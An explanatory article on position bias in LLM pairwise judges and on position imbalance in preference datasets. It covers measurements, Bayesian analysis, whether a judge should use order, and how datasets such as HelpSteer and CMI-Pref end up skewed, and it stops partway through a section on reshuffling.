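# Position as noise or as a predictor of the label in imbalanced preference datasets

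## What are position bias and position imbalance?

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it and a record of which response is better. Researchers use these datasets to test whether a language model can grade the output of other models, and to train models that do the grading. The order of the two responses should carry no information about their quality. Position bias is a grading model's tendency to favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. A dataset has position imbalance if the better response appears in one position more often than in the other.

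### Pairwise judging

A pairwise judge is a model that takes a prompt and two responses together as input and picks the better response. Its choice is called the verdict. A response's slot is its position in the judge's input, first or second. The gold label is the dataset's record of which response is better, and researchers treat it as correct when they score a judge.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
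| Prompt | How many days are there in a leap year? |
| Response in the first slot | 365. |
| Response in the second slot | 366, because February gains a day. |
| Gold label | Second |
| Judge's verdict | Second |

The judge is right on this pair because its verdict matches the gold label. Its accuracy is the share of all pairs on which the two match. A rule that always answers "first" would be wrong on this pair, but it would be right if the dataset had stored the same two responses in the opposite order.

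Some setups let the judge declare a tie as well as a winner, as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) do in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences a little over 80% of the time, and that humans agreed with one another at about the same rate. These rates are a reason to treat gold labels with some caution, because the labels are the standard for scoring but can still be wrong.

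The same dataset often serves for both testing and training. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used human comparisons of summaries and of chatbot replies to study whether a language model could replace human annotators as the source of preference labels. They tested the labelling model on samples of 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, counting how often its choice matched the human one. They trained reward models, which assign a numerical score to a response, on the full training portion of each dataset. Developers can also train a pairwise judge directly, and Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, cites JudgeLM as an example of a model fine-tuned for judging. A skewed order can therefore distort a test score and put a misleading pattern into training data.

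### A lean in the judge and a skew in the dataset

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on which slot a response occupies. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B to a question about business etiquette in Japan. When the GPT-3.5 answer came first, GPT-4 preferred it as more detailed, citing its coverage of dress and language. When the order was reversed, GPT-4 preferred the Vicuna answer as more detailed, citing its advice on titles and eye contact. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so a reader who saw only one order would have no reason to suspect bias. The study's standard instructions already told the judge to avoid position bias.

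A dataset has position imbalance when the gold response sits in one slot more than half the time. π is the share of pairs in which the gold response comes first, so a balanced dataset has a π of 0.5. Position imbalance doesn't depend on a judge, and an ordinary bookkeeping rule can cause it. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) converted SummEval, a collection of human ratings of machine-written news summaries, into pairs, always putting the summary from the lower-numbered system first. If higher-numbered systems tend to write better summaries, the second slot will therefore tend to win. Excluding ties, the second summary had the higher human rating in 52.7% of judgments, a slight imbalance.

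Because one property belongs to the judge and the other to the dataset, either can occur without the other.

| | Balanced dataset | Imbalanced dataset |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge without position bias** | Accuracy reflects how well the judge assesses content. | Accuracy still reflects how well the judge assesses content, since either order would give the same verdicts. |
| **Judge with position bias** | The bias causes real errors, and accuracy counts them fairly. | Accuracy is misleading: too high if judge and dataset lean to the same slot, too low if they lean to opposite slots. |

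"Too high" and "too low" here are relative to the judge's average accuracy if it saw every pair in both orders. Suppose a judge picks the second response whenever the two are close in quality. The same rule makes most of those close calls correct on a dataset where the gold response is mostly second, and wrong on one where it is mostly first.

The entry for a biased judge on balanced data holds when the order of each pair was random. Otherwise, a dataset with a π of exactly 0.5 could still put the easy pairs in one order and the hard pairs in the other, and a biased judge's accuracy on it could be misleading.

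### Which models can use position

A pairwise judge can use position because it receives the two responses in a definite order. Given a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂, the judge computes some function f(x, y₁, y₂). It can prefer a different response when the order is swapped and it computes f(x, y₂, y₁) instead.

The usual kind of reward model has a different form. It computes a score r(x, y) from the prompt and a single response. To compare two responses, one runs the model twice and takes the response with the higher score. Lee and colleagues give the standard training loss for one pair, where y_w is the preferred response, y_l is the other one and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1:

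loss = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

Training lowers this loss by pushing the preferred response's score above the other's. The loss does not depend on the stored order, so reversing every pair in the dataset and adjusting the labels to match would leave both scores and the loss unchanged. Such a model receives no information about slots, so it cannot learn to favour one, and position imbalance cannot affect its accuracy.

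Position can still affect a reward model indirectly, through its training labels. If a biased pairwise judge supplied those labels, some of them mark the worse response as preferred, and the reward model learns from those mistakes. As a result, it misjudges content but does not favor either position. A "reward model" can also use position directly if it reads both responses in one input, as a pairwise judge does.

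Scoring responses one at a time avoids position bias between them, but Zheng and colleagues, who call this method single answer grading, warn that it may miss subtle differences between two particular responses. They also expect absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. Pairwise judging therefore remains common, so it matters how strongly actual judges favor one position.

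### How much judges lean, and which way

Early studies found position bias in different directions. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested judges on pairs of deliberately similar answers and found that most favoured the first slot. GPT-4 was the most consistent, but it gave the same result in both orders only 65% of the time. Lee and colleagues tested three versions of Google's PaLM 2 and found that the large version picked the same slot in both orders on 18% of pairs, the small version on 21% and the extra-small version on 56%. The large version leaned towards the first slot and the other two towards the second.

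In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) tested a much wider range of judges, 15 in all, the newest from late 2024. The judges compared answers from two benchmarks, MT-Bench (general multi-turn questions) and DevBench (software development). Because a flipped verdict could reflect randomness in how language models generate text, Shi and colleagues also repeated identical queries. The capable judges generally gave their most frequent answer more than 85% of the time, and the best ones more than 95%, so chance is a poor explanation for their position bias.

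The table shows six of the judges. Consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge picked the same response in both orders. Lean ranges from −1 (entirely towards the first slot) to +1 (entirely towards the second).

| Judge | MT-Bench consistency | MT-Bench lean | DevBench consistency | DevBench lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
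| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |
| Gemini-1.0-pro | 0.57 | +0.30 | 0.66 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |

The direction of position bias varies between judges, and also between benchmarks for the same judge. Gemini-1.0-pro clearly favored the second slot on MT-Bench and slightly favored the first on DevBench. GPT-4 was almost neutral on one benchmark and favored the first slot on the other. Shi and colleagues allowed ties on DevBench but not on MT-Bench, so these differences may not come from the subject matter of the tasks alone. Whatever the cause, a judge's position bias on one task is a weak guide to its bias on another.

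Shi and colleagues also report that bias grows as the two responses get closer in quality, while the length of the prompt and responses matters very little. The quality finding is plausible, since position can have more influence when a judge sees little difference between the responses. But it follows partly from how they measured quality. They calculated the quality gap from the judges' own verdicts and counted each inconsistent pair of verdicts as a tie. Two models that a judge often compares inconsistently must therefore show a small gap, whatever the true difference between them. The low consistency that Zheng and colleagues found is useful here because they made their answers similar by generating both from the same model, and did not rely on the judge's verdicts to measure how close they were.

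Zhang and colleagues provide more recent counts. They showed pairs of SummEval summaries to three judges in both orders and turned off random sampling, so the order of the summaries was the main difference between the two queries.

| Judge | Pairs with an order-dependent verdict | First slot both times | Second slot both times | Other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
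| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

The main experiments in that study used 1,000 pairs. If the swap counts cover the same pairs, the order of the summaries affected about nine in ten of Claude-Haiku-4.5's verdicts and about one in seven of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. All three judges favor the second slot, so their position bias varies widely in size but not in direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pooling such judges cancels opposing effects, but it can't cancel the bias of these three because they all favor the same slot.

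Zhang and colleagues model the log-odds that a judge prefers response A to response B as 2θ + 2β when A comes first and 2θ − 2β when B comes first, where θ is the strength of the preference for A's content and β is the judge's lean towards the first slot. Judgments from a single order show only the combined effect of θ and β, so they can't distinguish a strong preference from a strong lean. Using both orders, Zhang and colleagues estimate β at about −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5. For two equally good summaries, and leaving ties aside, these values imply odds in favour of the second slot of roughly 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1. The prompt required a one-letter answer with no explanation, and it is unclear whether Claude-Haiku-4.5 would lean as heavily if it could reason first.

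One result appears to contradict the figure for GPT-4o-mini. Yagubyan reports that this judge favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, or 72%. This is weak evidence that it favours the first position, because the sample is small and GPT-4o-mini itself always wrote the response labelled as first. As Yagubyan acknowledges, the judge may have preferred its own writing. The SummEval counts deserve more weight, at least for summaries, because they come from many more pairs and a direct swap of the order.

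Because judges differ in position bias, position imbalance can change which of two judges appears better, even if their ability to assess content stays the same. Claude-Haiku-4.5 would gain far more from its position bias than DeepSeek-V4-Flash would on a dataset whose gold responses are mostly second, and it would lose far more on one where they are mostly first.

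## When is position noise, and when does it predict the label?

How much a judge can gain by following position depends on π, the share of pairs in which the gold response comes first.

### How much the slot reveals

Suppose someone draws one response at random from a pair and asks whether it is the gold response. The chance is one half, so the uncertainty is one bit, the same as for a fair coin. If the response turns out to be in the first slot, the chance becomes π. If it is in the second slot, the chance becomes 1 − π. Either way, the uncertainty that remains is the binary entropy of π:

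H(π) = −π log₂ π − (1 − π) log₂(1 − π)

The slot therefore gives 1 − H(π) bits about the label, which is zero at π = 0.5 and positive at every other value. The prior log-odds, ln(π/(1 − π)), express the same imbalance in a form that is easy to combine with evidence from content.

| π | Information from the slot (bits) | Prior log-odds for the first slot |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.405 |
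| 0.7 | 0.119 | 0.847 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 2.197 |

A π of 0.3 gives the same number of bits as 0.7, but its log-odds are negative (−0.847) because the second slot is more likely.

The slot can noticeably affect accuracy even when it carries little information about the label. At π = 0.6, it supplies only 0.029 bits, yet the always-first baseline, which picks the first response in every pair, is right 60% of the time. Near π = 0.5, the information grows with the square of the imbalance, while the baseline's accuracy grows linearly.

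Any information that position carries about the label comes from how someone arranged the pairs. Swapping the order of the responses in a random half of the pairs, and changing the labels to match, brings π to about 0.5 without altering any response. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on metrics for judges, describes pairwise labels as inherently balanced and so treats plain accuracy as suitable for them. That is safe when someone has randomized the order, as Norman, Rivera and Hughes did for the benchmark RewardBench in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), but the pairwise format alone doesn't guarantee balance.

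### Random error and systematic lean

People use "noise" for two different faults in a judge. One is random error, where the judge gives different verdicts to identical queries. The other is a systematic bias towards one position that is unrelated to the labels.

Yagubyan measured random error by asking a judge the same question 50 times. The preference flipped 13.6% of the time, averaged over two small OpenAI models and 29 questions. A judge can have almost no random error and still favor one position. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picked the first response would be perfectly repeatable and as biased as possible. They measured test–retest reliability, which is a judge's agreement with itself on repeated queries, and positional distance, which is how far the first slot's share of wins is from one half. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 and a positional distance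 of 0.192, the largest among 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a distance of 0.125.

On a balanced dataset, always picking the first response lowers accuracy as much as guessing at random. Suppose a judge is right on 80% of pairs when it considers content, but on 30% of pairs it ignores content and picks the first response. If the first response is the correct choice in half of the pairs (π = 0.5), the judge's accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 50% = 71%. A judge that tossed a coin on the same 30% of pairs would also score 71%, which is one reason to call the lean toward the first response noise. On imbalanced datasets, the leaning judge scores 77% at π = 0.7 and 65% at π = 0.3, while the coin-tossing judge scores 71% on both.

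A majority vote over many identical queries reduces a judge's random error but not its lean towards one slot. Swapping the order of the responses exposes that lean. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) scores verdicts from +2, for "first response much better", to −2, for "second response much better". Let q be the judge's preference for a particular response and b its preference for the first slot. The verdict is q + b when that response comes first and −q + b when it comes second, so half the difference between the verdicts gives q and half their sum gives b. A judge that scores +2 in the first order and 0 in the second has q = 1 and b = 1. The method assumes that the five verdicts are evenly spaced, and it can be inaccurate near the ends of the scale. The paper reports a small lean towards the second slot in a DeepSeek and a Qwen judge, whose preferences still tracked quality, and a dominant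 lean towards the first slot in a Nemotron judge.

An analyst who ignores the order of responses can mistake position bias for random error. *OSCAR* (2026), which models judges' sensitivity to quality, shows that leaving position bias out of the model makes a judge look worse at distinguishing better responses from worse ones. For responses of nearly equal quality, the judge's log-odds appear to respond to quality only 1 − D² times as strongly as they really do. D is the gap between the judge's chances of picking the first and the second slot when the responses are equally good. A judge that picks the first of two equally good responses 80% of the time has a D of 0.6, so it appears to have only 64% of its true sensitivity.

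### When ignoring content is the most accurate rule

Suppose a judge's reading of content produces only a yes-or-no cue, pointing to the first response or to the second. The cue is right with probability a, which is above 0.5 and the same whichever slot holds the gold response. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the first response is better are the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the cue:

- If the cue points to the first response, the odds are π/(1 − π) × a/(1 − a).
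- If the cue points to the second response, the odds are π/(1 − π) × (1 − a)/a.

Suppose π is above 0.5. When the cue points to the first response, position and content both favour that response. When the cue points to the second, the first is still more likely to be preferred if π(1 − a) > (1 − π)a, which simplifies to π > a. In that case, the most accurate rule always picks the first response and ignores content. If π is between 0.5 and a, the most accurate rule follows the cue on every pair, and position adds no accuracy. By the same reasoning, always picking the second response is most accurate when 1 − π exceeds a.

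With π = 0.7 and a = 0.65, a thousand pairs divide as follows.

| | Cue points to first | Cue points to second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gold response first** | 455 | 245 | 700 |
| **Gold response second** | 105 | 195 | 300 |

The content cue points to the second response on 440 pairs, but the first response is better on 245 of them, or 56%. Following the cue gets 650 pairs right, while always picking the first response gets 700 right. If the dataset changes to π = 0.3, the accuracy of always picking the first response falls from 70% to 30%, while the accuracy of following the cue stays at 65%.

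A developer who compares these two rules by fixed-order accuracy, showing each pair once in its stored order, would choose the one that never reads the responses. A modest imbalance is enough for an always-first rule to beat a weak content judge, but π must exceed 0.95 for it to beat a judge that is right on 95% of pairs.

### When the evidence comes in degrees

Most judges can do better than a yes-or-no cue, because content settles some pairs clearly and leaves others close. Let L be the log of the ratio between how probable the observed content would be if the first response were better and how probable it would be if the second were better. Bayes' rule then becomes a sum:

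log-odds for the first response = L + ln(π/(1 − π))

At π = 0.7, the most accurate rule picks the first response unless L is below −0.847, which means that content alone would give the second response more than a 70% chance of being better. Position therefore changes the choice only on close pairs, where that chance is between 50% and 70%.

The next table gives results for two judges whose evidence follows a bell curve of the same width for both labels. Judging from content alone, one is right on 65% of pairs and the other on 85%. "With prior" means the judge adds the log-odds for π = 0.7 on every dataset, including those where that value of π is wrong.

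| Judge | π = 0.7 | π = 0.5 | π = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker judge, content only | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Weaker judge, with prior | 72% | 58% | 45% |
| Stronger judge, content only | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Stronger judge, with prior | 87% | 83% | 79% |

With the prior, the weaker judge beats both content alone and the always-first baseline on the dataset whose imbalance matches the prior, but it loses about 20 points when the imbalance reverses. The prior affects the stronger judge less because fewer of its pairs are close. That judge gains about 2 points when the imbalance matches and could lose about 6 if it reverses.

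An actual judge's lean toward one position works like this prior. Like Zhang and colleagues, *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) models the log-odds that a judge picks the first response as the judge's preference for that response's content plus an order offset b, which does not depend on what the responses say. If the content preference accurately measures the evidence, the offset is right for a dataset where ln(π/(1 − π)) = b and wrong for any other.

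By this measure, all three judges that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned further than SummEval's slight imbalance would justify. Claude-Haiku-4.5's offset would be justified if the gold response came second in 99% of pairs. These leans are unlikely to reflect a stable prior about how datasets are arranged, since Norman and colleagues found that Claude-Haiku-4.5's choices on MT-Bench were only 4.1 points from an even split between the slots.

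Shi and colleagues found more position bias between responses of similar quality. A constant offset, no stronger on those pairs than on others, could also explain this.

### The case against using position

When position predicts the label, using it may raise a judge's accuracy, but that doesn't settle whether the judge should use it. One argument against this is that a response's quality doesn't depend on its position, so the verdict shouldn't either.

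Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) formalize this kind of requirement in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let Z be something that should not influence a prediction, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had been z. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′. For a pairwise judge, Z is the order of the responses and f returns the response the judge picks. The judge's answer must therefore switch between "first" and "second" when the order is swapped, so that it still names the same response.

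They also trained classifiers to predict whether readers found Amazon reviews helpful, on data where positive sentiment usually went with an unhelpful label. Ordinary classifiers relied on that association, and their accuracy fell below chance when the researchers reversed it strongly enough. Classifiers pushed towards invariance were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, but their accuracy fell less as the association changed. The always-first rule is the simplest example of this trade-off.

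Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that succeeds on test data resembling the training data and fails on data that differ systematically. In their simplest example, a network is trained to distinguish stars from moons on images that show stars only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The network learns the locations, so it does well on new images arranged the same way but guesses at random once location no longer predicts the shape. The positional shortcut, which uses the slot in place of content, is the same kind of rule. A test set split at random from a dataset with π = 0.7 also has a π of about 0.7, so the shortcut would still beat chance on an ordinary held-out test.

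The common objection that invariance can discard useful information has little force for position. Swapping two finished responses leaves every word of both intact, so an order-invariant judge loses no evidence about their quality. The objection is more serious for words. Veitch and colleagues prove that an invariant predictor leaves out any part of the input that Z influences, even if that part helps to predict the label everywhere. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) finds invariance appropriate only for features that are irrelevant to the label, not for those on which the label really depends. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) warns that too much balancing removes meaningful signal along with spurious correlations. Removing the link between "not" and a label, for instance, can damage the meaning of a sentence.

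The strictest argument against shortcuts also applies better to position than to words. *Competency Problems* (2021) treats every correlation between a single input feature and the label as spurious, and argues that in language tasks no single feature's value should make one label more likely than another. Eisenstein (2022) replies in *Informativeness and Invariance* that words almost never meet this standard. In restaurant reviews, "pizza" may predict a positive label because the reviewers like pizza, while "amazing" predicts it because of what the word means. He recommends concentrating on features that predict the label even though changing them would not change it. Position in an imbalanced dataset is such a feature, and unlike with words, random ordering can make it meet the strict standard almost exactly.

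### The case for using position

On the opposing view, any feature that predicts the label under the conditions of use is information. Suppose the first slot always holds the output of a stronger system. The slot then identifies the system, and a forecaster who knows which system is stronger has good reason to use that knowledge.

*The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) gives an example of a correlation that is spurious in the statistical sense but still useful for prediction. The brightness of the night predicts the tides, although neither causes the other, because the phase of the moon affects both. Of the 287 papers on spurious correlations that Bell and Wang examined, 44% objected to such correlations because they fail to generalize, while only 4% relied on a causal definition. They add that no function can generalize to every possible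 distribution, so anyone who demands generalization has to specify which distributions matter. The generalization objection is much weaker if the stronger system will always come first.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) develops the case with images of handwritten digits. A digit's shape gives the right label 75% of the time in every dataset. Colour is more informative, but its relation to the label changes between datasets. A model that uses only shape is therefore less accurate than it could be with colour. The paper proposes using the predictions from shape to relearn how colour relates to the label in each new dataset, rather than carrying over the old relation, which it calls unreliable.

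A similar procedure could estimate π without gold labels. A content judge with accuracy a picks the first response on a share r = πa + (1 − π)(1 − a) of pairs, so π = (r − (1 − a))/(2a − 1). If a is 0.65 and the judge picks the first response on 56% of pairs, the estimate of π is 0.7. But this works only if the judge has no position bias. A judge that favours the first slot would raise r and make the estimate of π too high.

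### What the judge is for

Whether to treat position as noise or as a predictor of the label depends on how people will use the verdicts. Suppose the weaker judge from the graded example compares pairs in which the first slot always holds system A, whose response is better on 70% of pairs.

A judge that uses the slot can't measure how much better A is than its rival. With the slot as a prior, the judge picks A on 88% of pairs. If a later version of A is only as good as its rival, the judge still picks it on 85% of pairs. A judge that uses content alone picks A on 56% of pairs in the first case and 50% in the second. This understates A's original lead but correctly shows that the later version is no better than its rival.

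The case for the prior is stronger when producing training labels, since it raises the share of correct labels from 65% to 72%. But with the prior, the judge labels 93% of pairs correctly when A's response is better and only 24% when the rival's is. A model trained on those labels would see few correctly labeled pairs where the rival does better, and those are the pairs it could learn from to recognize when A's usual advantage doesn't hold.

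The case for using position is strongest when the judge has to choose which of two responses to send to a user and the stronger system reliably comes first, because position then improves accuracy. But the judge itself doesn't need to use position. It can score the content in an order-independent way, and the developer can add the log-odds for system A afterwards. This gives the same sum and therefore the same accuracy, and the developer can change or remove the prior if one of the systems improves or the order changes.

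## Do real preference datasets favour one position?

Some real preference datasets favour one position. In one large set of human labels, the better response is second in about 53% of pairs, and some model-labelled data is more skewed. The size of a skew is easy to measure, but its cause is harder to establish, and whether reordering the pairs repairs the data depends on the cause.

### The counts in HelpSteer2-Preference

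*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports slot counts for a dataset of human judgments collected for NVIDIA. Three to five annotators worked independently on each task. Each annotator saw a prompt and two responses, scored each response separately for helpfulness and other qualities, and then stated a preference on a scale from −3 (Response 1 is much better) to +3 (Response 2 is much better). The scale had no option for a tie, though annotators could declare both responses invalid.

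The researchers averaged the three preferences closest to one another and rounded the result. They dropped the 10% of tasks on which those three were more than two points apart. About 22% of the remaining tasks rounded to zero because the annotators disagreed about which response was better. The table includes those tasks. Its last column and its row for stronger preferences are calculated from the published figures.

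| | Response 1 ahead | Response 2 ahead | Response 2's share of decided tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 36.5% | 41.6% | 53.3% |
| Slight preferences only | 14.8% | 18.5% | 55.6% |
| Stronger preferences only | 21.7% | 23.1% | 51.6% |
| Helpfulness score | 33.9% | 39.3% | 53.7% |

π is about 0.467, so a rule that always picked the second response would be right on 53.3% of decided pairs.

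Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models wrote Response 2 more often than Response 1, or that annotators have a recency bias and favour the response they read last. They consider the gap of 5.1 percentage points small compared with the position bias of GPT-4 and Claude, for which they cite figures of 25% to 75% from Zheng and colleagues. But those figures come from deliberately similar answers, where order matters most. People might also show more position bias on such pairs.

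### Stronger models or recency bias?

Annotators scored the helpfulness of each response separately, and Response 2 still scored higher, which seems to favour the first explanation. But the same annotators gave both the scores and the preferences while seeing both responses. A recency bias could have raised the later response's score too, so the scores are not an independent check.

The skew toward Response 2 is largest among slight preferences, which suggests that it comes from the order of the responses rather than from stronger models. A stronger model usually wins a larger share of the lopsided comparisons than of the close ones, so if Response 2 came from stronger models more often, the skew should be largest among strong preferences. Order, by contrast, can affect the choice more easily when the preference is slight. This evidence is not decisive, because the models behind Response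 2 could have been only slightly better.

Splitting the counts by source model would distinguish between the explanations. Suppose a strong model and a weak one generate 1,200 pairs between them, and the second response wins 640 of these, or 53.3%. Either of the following could produce that total.

| | Second response wins when the strong model is second | Second response wins when the strong model is first | Mean of the two rates |
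|---|---|---|---|
| **Uneven sources, unbiased annotators** | 490 of 700 (70%) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 50% |
| **Even sources, recency bias** | 440 of 600 (73.3%) | 200 of 600 (33.3%) | 53.3% |

With unbiased annotators, the strong model wins 70% of its comparisons in either slot, and the whole skew arises because it is second in 700 of the 1,200 pairs. With a recency bias, each model wins more often when it is second. Averaging the two models' win rates in the second slot gives both orders equal weight, so it removes the effect of uneven placement and leaves the annotators' position bias. An analyst can run this test on an existing dataset if it records which model wrote each response and each pair of models appears in both orders often enough.

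Showing people the same pair in both orders can settle the matter without source labels. *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) describes this design for human annotators, using 15 randomly sampled pairs and the same 15 reversed. An annotator's bias score is the number of biased pairs divided by 15. One pair changes the score by almost 7 percentage points, so detecting a position preference as small as the one in HelpSteer2-Preference would take many annotators. The analysis should also compare how often annotators choose the first position in both orders with how often they choose the second in both, because careless annotators can contradict themselves without favouring either position.

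### How a skew arises

Many preference files label responses as chosen or rejected without assigning them positions. A task in the benchmark RewardBench, for instance, consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. That is enough for most reward models, but a pairwise judge needs the two responses in some order. Code that inserts the chosen field and then the rejected field puts the chosen response first in every pair.

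A similar mistake occurred with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that the source data always lists the correct answer as Option 1 and that the study's interface kept that order. Participants chose Option 1 on 38.2% of GPQA questions, compared with 20.9% on other datasets with a random order. The paper treats the difference as a sign of positional bias. But because Option 1 was always correct on GPQA, 38.2% is also the participants' accuracy there, and anyone with some knowledge of the subject would beat the 25% expected from guessing. The count of choices therefore cannot distinguish a preference for the first option from knowledge of the answer.

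**A slot tied to a source.** The SummEval pairs described earlier, where the lower-numbered system always came first, have a slight skew of this kind. A larger one appears in CMI-Pref-Pseudo, a dataset of about 110,000 pairs of machine-generated music clips. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *CMI-RewardBench*, had the model Qwen3-Omni compare each pair in both orders, and kept a label only if the verdict stayed the same. These are the results for musicality:

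| | Clip A wins | Clip B wins | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shown first | 51.96% | 40.96% | 7.08% |
| A shown second | 59.27% | 33.48% | 7.25% |
| Labels kept after the check | 57.80% | 36.97% | 5.22% |

Both causes of skew are visible here. Each clip does better in the second slot, so Qwen3-Omni is biased towards that slot. Averaged over the two orders, A still wins 55.6% of the time and B 37.2%. The slot bias cannot explain this gap, because each clip appeared once in each slot, so the gap must come from which clips the pipeline listed as A. Ma and colleagues confirm that they did not shuffle the pairs and say uneven labels are therefore normal.

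The favoured position can differ between two kinds of label in the same file. Excluding ties, 61% of the musicality labels favour A, but 53% of the labels for how well the music follows its instructions favour B.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later NVIDIA dataset, shows how an overall average can hide a skew. Its responses come from 17 models, and it uses the same scale from −3 to +3. The standard errors below are calculated from the published standard deviations and sample sizes.

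| Subset | Samples | Mean preference | Distance from zero in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | +0.030 | 2.0 |
| STEM | 4,918 | +0.023 | 0.8 |
| Code | 8,857 | −0.128 | 6.3 |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | +0.042 | 2.2 |
| All | 40,476 | −0.003 | 0.3 |

The means are small compared with the standard deviations of about 2, so the researchers conclude that position bias is low. That is fair as a description of its size, but the imbalance in the Code subset isn't necessarily due to chance. The total looks balanced only because Code leans towards Response 1 while the other subsets lean slightly towards Response 2. A recency bias shared by all annotators would push every subset towards Response 2, so something else probably affected Code, perhaps an uneven assignment of models to slots. The researchers name the same two possible causes as for the earlier dataset. They give no slot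 percentages, and these can't be calculated from the means, because a few strong preferences can move a mean as far as many slight ones.

**Human annotators.** The multiple-choice study contains some indirect evidence that order affects people. Where the option order was random, someone with no positional preference should pick Option 1 a quarter of the time, regardless of what they know. Participants picked it on 20.9% of 1,618 questions, about 66 fewer than expected, which fits a mild preference for later options. This calculation assumes four options per question, as the paper does. Choosing among four short answers also differs from comparing two long responses.

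Having more annotators per task does little to reduce position bias if they all read the responses in the same order, because averaging does not remove a bias that most of them share. Randomizing the order separately for each annotator would partly cancel the bias within a task.

A language model that labels each pair once, in one order, transfers its position bias to the dataset. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that judges picked the first slot in both orders for 15.0% of comparisons and the second slot in both orders for 4.2%. If the remaining comparisons divide evenly between the slots, labelling each pair once in a random order would favour the first slot by about 11 percentage points, twice the gap in HelpSteer2-Preference.

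Individual labellers vary far more than this average suggests. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which a language model chose between two texts, with every pair shown in both orders. An unbiased model would choose the first text half the time, but the actual rate ranged from 10.9% for GPT-3.5 on film summaries to 92.3% for Llama 3.1 70B on product texts. GPT-3.5 also chose the first text 11% of the time in one run and 49% in another run of the same comparison on the same day, so a correction estimated from one run may not work for another.

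Newer or more capable models don't all behave alike either. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models which reason at length before answering favour the last response on human-preference datasets, and conjectures that they learned to treat later text as the conclusion of earlier reasoning. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (Sana, Wu and Wells, 2026) found only a small order effect in GPT-5.2. The model ranked five randomly ordered responses 15,000 times, and a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if order had no effect.

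### Ordering rules of public datasets

The code that prepares a dataset often sets the ordering rule, so two research groups can use the same labels with different values of π.

| Data | How the pairs get their order | Slot balance |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Response 1 and Response 2 as annotators saw them; possibly uneven sources | 53.3% second |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Same format, two different models per prompt | Near even overall; Code leans to the first |
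| CMI-Pref-Pseudo | Fixed labels A and B, no shuffling | Musicality 61% A; instruction-following 53% B |
| RewardBench | Chosen and rejected fields; the user's code sets the order | 100% first if the code keeps that order |
| PRISM, as prepared by Sana and colleagues | Chosen and rejected responses derived from scores | No slots until a user assigns them |
| LMArena 100k, PRISM and Community Alignment, as combined by Wedgwood and colleagues | Random assignment to A and B | About even by design |

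The last row refers to *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026), which merged three collections of human preferences into 27,734 comparisons. With that many pairs, random assignment keeps the share of preferred responses in each slot within about 0.6 percentage points of one half 95% of the time.

A preference dataset may have no natural order for the two responses in a pair. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations rated by people from many countries, raters scored several responses at each turn. Sana and colleagues formed a pair wherever two scores differed, which produced 57,750 pairs from 1,394 raters. The data records which response each rater preferred, but the order of the two responses in a judge's prompt is chosen later.

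The table leaves out several other common test sets: the human votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench, the reward-model benchmark PPE, JudgeBench (which pairs correct answers with incorrect ones), and the image-preference dataset HPDv3. Before scoring a pairwise judge on any of them, users should look up the ordering rule and count the labels in their copy to check whether the preferred answer appears equally often in each position.

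### What reshuffling repairs

Reshuffling swaps the order in a random half of the pairs, which brings π close to 0.5 whatever caused the skew. Whether the labels are sound still depends on the cause.

| Cause of the skew | Link between slot and label | Labels after reshuffling |
|---|---|---|
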